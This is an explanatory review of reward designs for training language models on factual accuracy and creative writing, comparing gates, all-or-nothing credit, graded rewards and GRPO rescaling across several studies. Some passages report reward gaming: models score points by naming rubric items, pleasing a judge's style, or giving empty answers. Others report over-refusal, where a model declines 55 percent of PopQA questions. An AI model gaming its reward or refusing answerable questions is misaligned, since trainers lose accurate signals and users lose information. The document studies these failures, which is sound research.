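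The researchers don't know why writing was different. Part of the reason may be that merely naming a rubric item earned only about 1.3 points in writing, compared with 7.3 in medicine. However, adding substantive unrequested material earned almost as much in writing as in medicine. The researchers suggest that writing models may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end, but in their own comparison, the material's position made little difference to the reward.

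These results are also weak evidence of whether the writing was true. Only one of the four general criteria comes close to measuring accuracy, and a children's story can score well on the other three even if it contains the false claim that the sky reflects the ocean. When the two scores are added together, the story's charm could still make up for that claim during training, even if training on the sum improves the writing overall.

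### All-or-nothing credit for factual answers

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward that has no score for writing. A judge compares the whole answer with passages from web pages. The answer gets 1 if the judge finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior, which is meant to preserve its other abilities.

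With all-or-nothing credit, the average share of unsupported claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell from 61.9 to 37.5 percent. A graded reward, based on the share of claims that the evidence supports, lowered it to 40.6 percent. The two rewards differed more on AlpacaEval, a test of general quality in which a judge compares answers to everyday requests. The score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with all-or-nothing credit and to 42.2 with the graded reward.

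The answers became shorter but lost few correct facts. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Most of the lost claims were therefore wrong or unsupported. On AlpacaEval, the answers were also shorter but won about as often as before.

After training, the model often declined to answer short questions. The reward scores "I don't know" as highly as a correct answer, and the model declined 55.2 percent of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent. When Chen and colleagues made it answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6 percent, compared with 20.2 percent before training, so it had kept its knowledge but become more selective about which questions it answered.

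The reward alone doesn't prevent a model from becoming uninformative, since an empty answer contradicts nothing. With a weaker KL penalty, the model produced very short answers of little use. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if a model's score fell by more than 10 percent on any general test, which partly guarantees that losses on those tests stay small. The comparison model, trained with the graded reward, lost 22.8 percent on AlpacaEval, so the limit evidently didn't protect it in the same way.

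Rewarding detail directly has its own drawbacks. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* tried two rewards for more informative answers and found a trade-off between the number of claims and their accuracy. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* trained a model with the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which also counts detail. Precision rose slightly but the number of supported claims fell, though the model received only a tenth of the original amount of training.

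The same researchers tried to reproduce five published methods, but none could be fully reproduced. On a common set of tests, the methods brought almost no significant improvement over the untrained model. All-or-nothing credit was not among the five, so its results still need an independent check. It was also not tested on creative writing, and an answer can be accurate and useful but completely unoriginal.

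### What happens after every answer passes

A gate changes the reward only for answers that fail it. Once a model has learned to pass nearly every time, the other scores determine which answers training encourages, and small differences in those scores can have large effects.

*CONCUR* (Leng, Si et al., 2026) shows this for a variant of GRPO that rescales each reward separately before adding them. Suppose a model gives eight correct answers to a math problem, and one of them gets a length reward 0.01 lower than the rest. After rescaling, that answer scores −2.47. In a group with four correct answers and four wrong ones, each wrong answer scores −1.87. Training would then discourage a correct answer that is slightly too long more strongly than a wrong one.

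The same thing could happen with stories about the sky. If eight stories all pass the accuracy check and their creativity scores range only from 0.79 to 0.80, ordinary GRPO magnifies the differences until they count about as much as they would if the scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Since judges of creativity are unreliable, much of what the model learns at that stage could be noise.

Removing the secondary rewards isn't a good general solution. When Leng and colleagues did so, math scores rose by 7.9 points but writing scores fell by 5.3. Their default method keeps these rewards but gives all answers with a perfect main score the same secondary score. On average, it did better than either removing the rewards or keeping them unchanged. For a sky story, though, it would stop rewarding originality among fully accurate stories, where a parent would most want it. A second version can keep that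 reward, but only if the main score is graded and the secondary score tends to agree with it.

### Which experiments isolate the rule

To show that the combination rule made a difference, an experiment must change nothing else. The table compares the main experiments on this point.

| Comparison | Kept the same | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| *HARPO*: gate or equal mixture | Starting model, training data, judge | The rule and apparently the order of the data |
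| Liao and colleagues: RLMR without filtering or average | Starting model, prompts, both scorers | The rule |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*: groups or sum | Starting model, prompts, judge, wording of the criteria | The rule |
| Chen and colleagues: all-or-nothing or graded credit | Starting model, prompts, judge | The rule, the way of checking and what counts as an error |

The medical experiment is the most convincing, because its researchers changed only how they combined the criteria and repeated the training three times. They also found the same pattern in a model with 8 billion parameters. In science, however, grouping the original criteria recovered little of ProRubric's benefit, most of which depended on rewriting them. RLMR is the best evidence for creative writing, although it concerns requirements other than truth.

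Chen and colleagues' main comparison is harder to interpret because their all-or-nothing reward penalizes only contradictions, while the graded one also gives no credit for claims without evidence. When they replaced the all-or-nothing verdict with a rating from 0 to 10 by the same judge, the model learned to score higher by writing in styles the judge preferred, which suggests that all-or-nothing scoring helped. But converting the graded reward to pass or fail, with a threshold of 50 percent, still made general answers worse, so all-or-nothing scoring alone wasn't enough.

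Lv and colleagues also kept the rubrics the same when they compared strict gates with a sum, and the strict gates did worse. RLMR and the all-or-nothing reward probably avoided that problem because each depends on only one overall verdict per answer.
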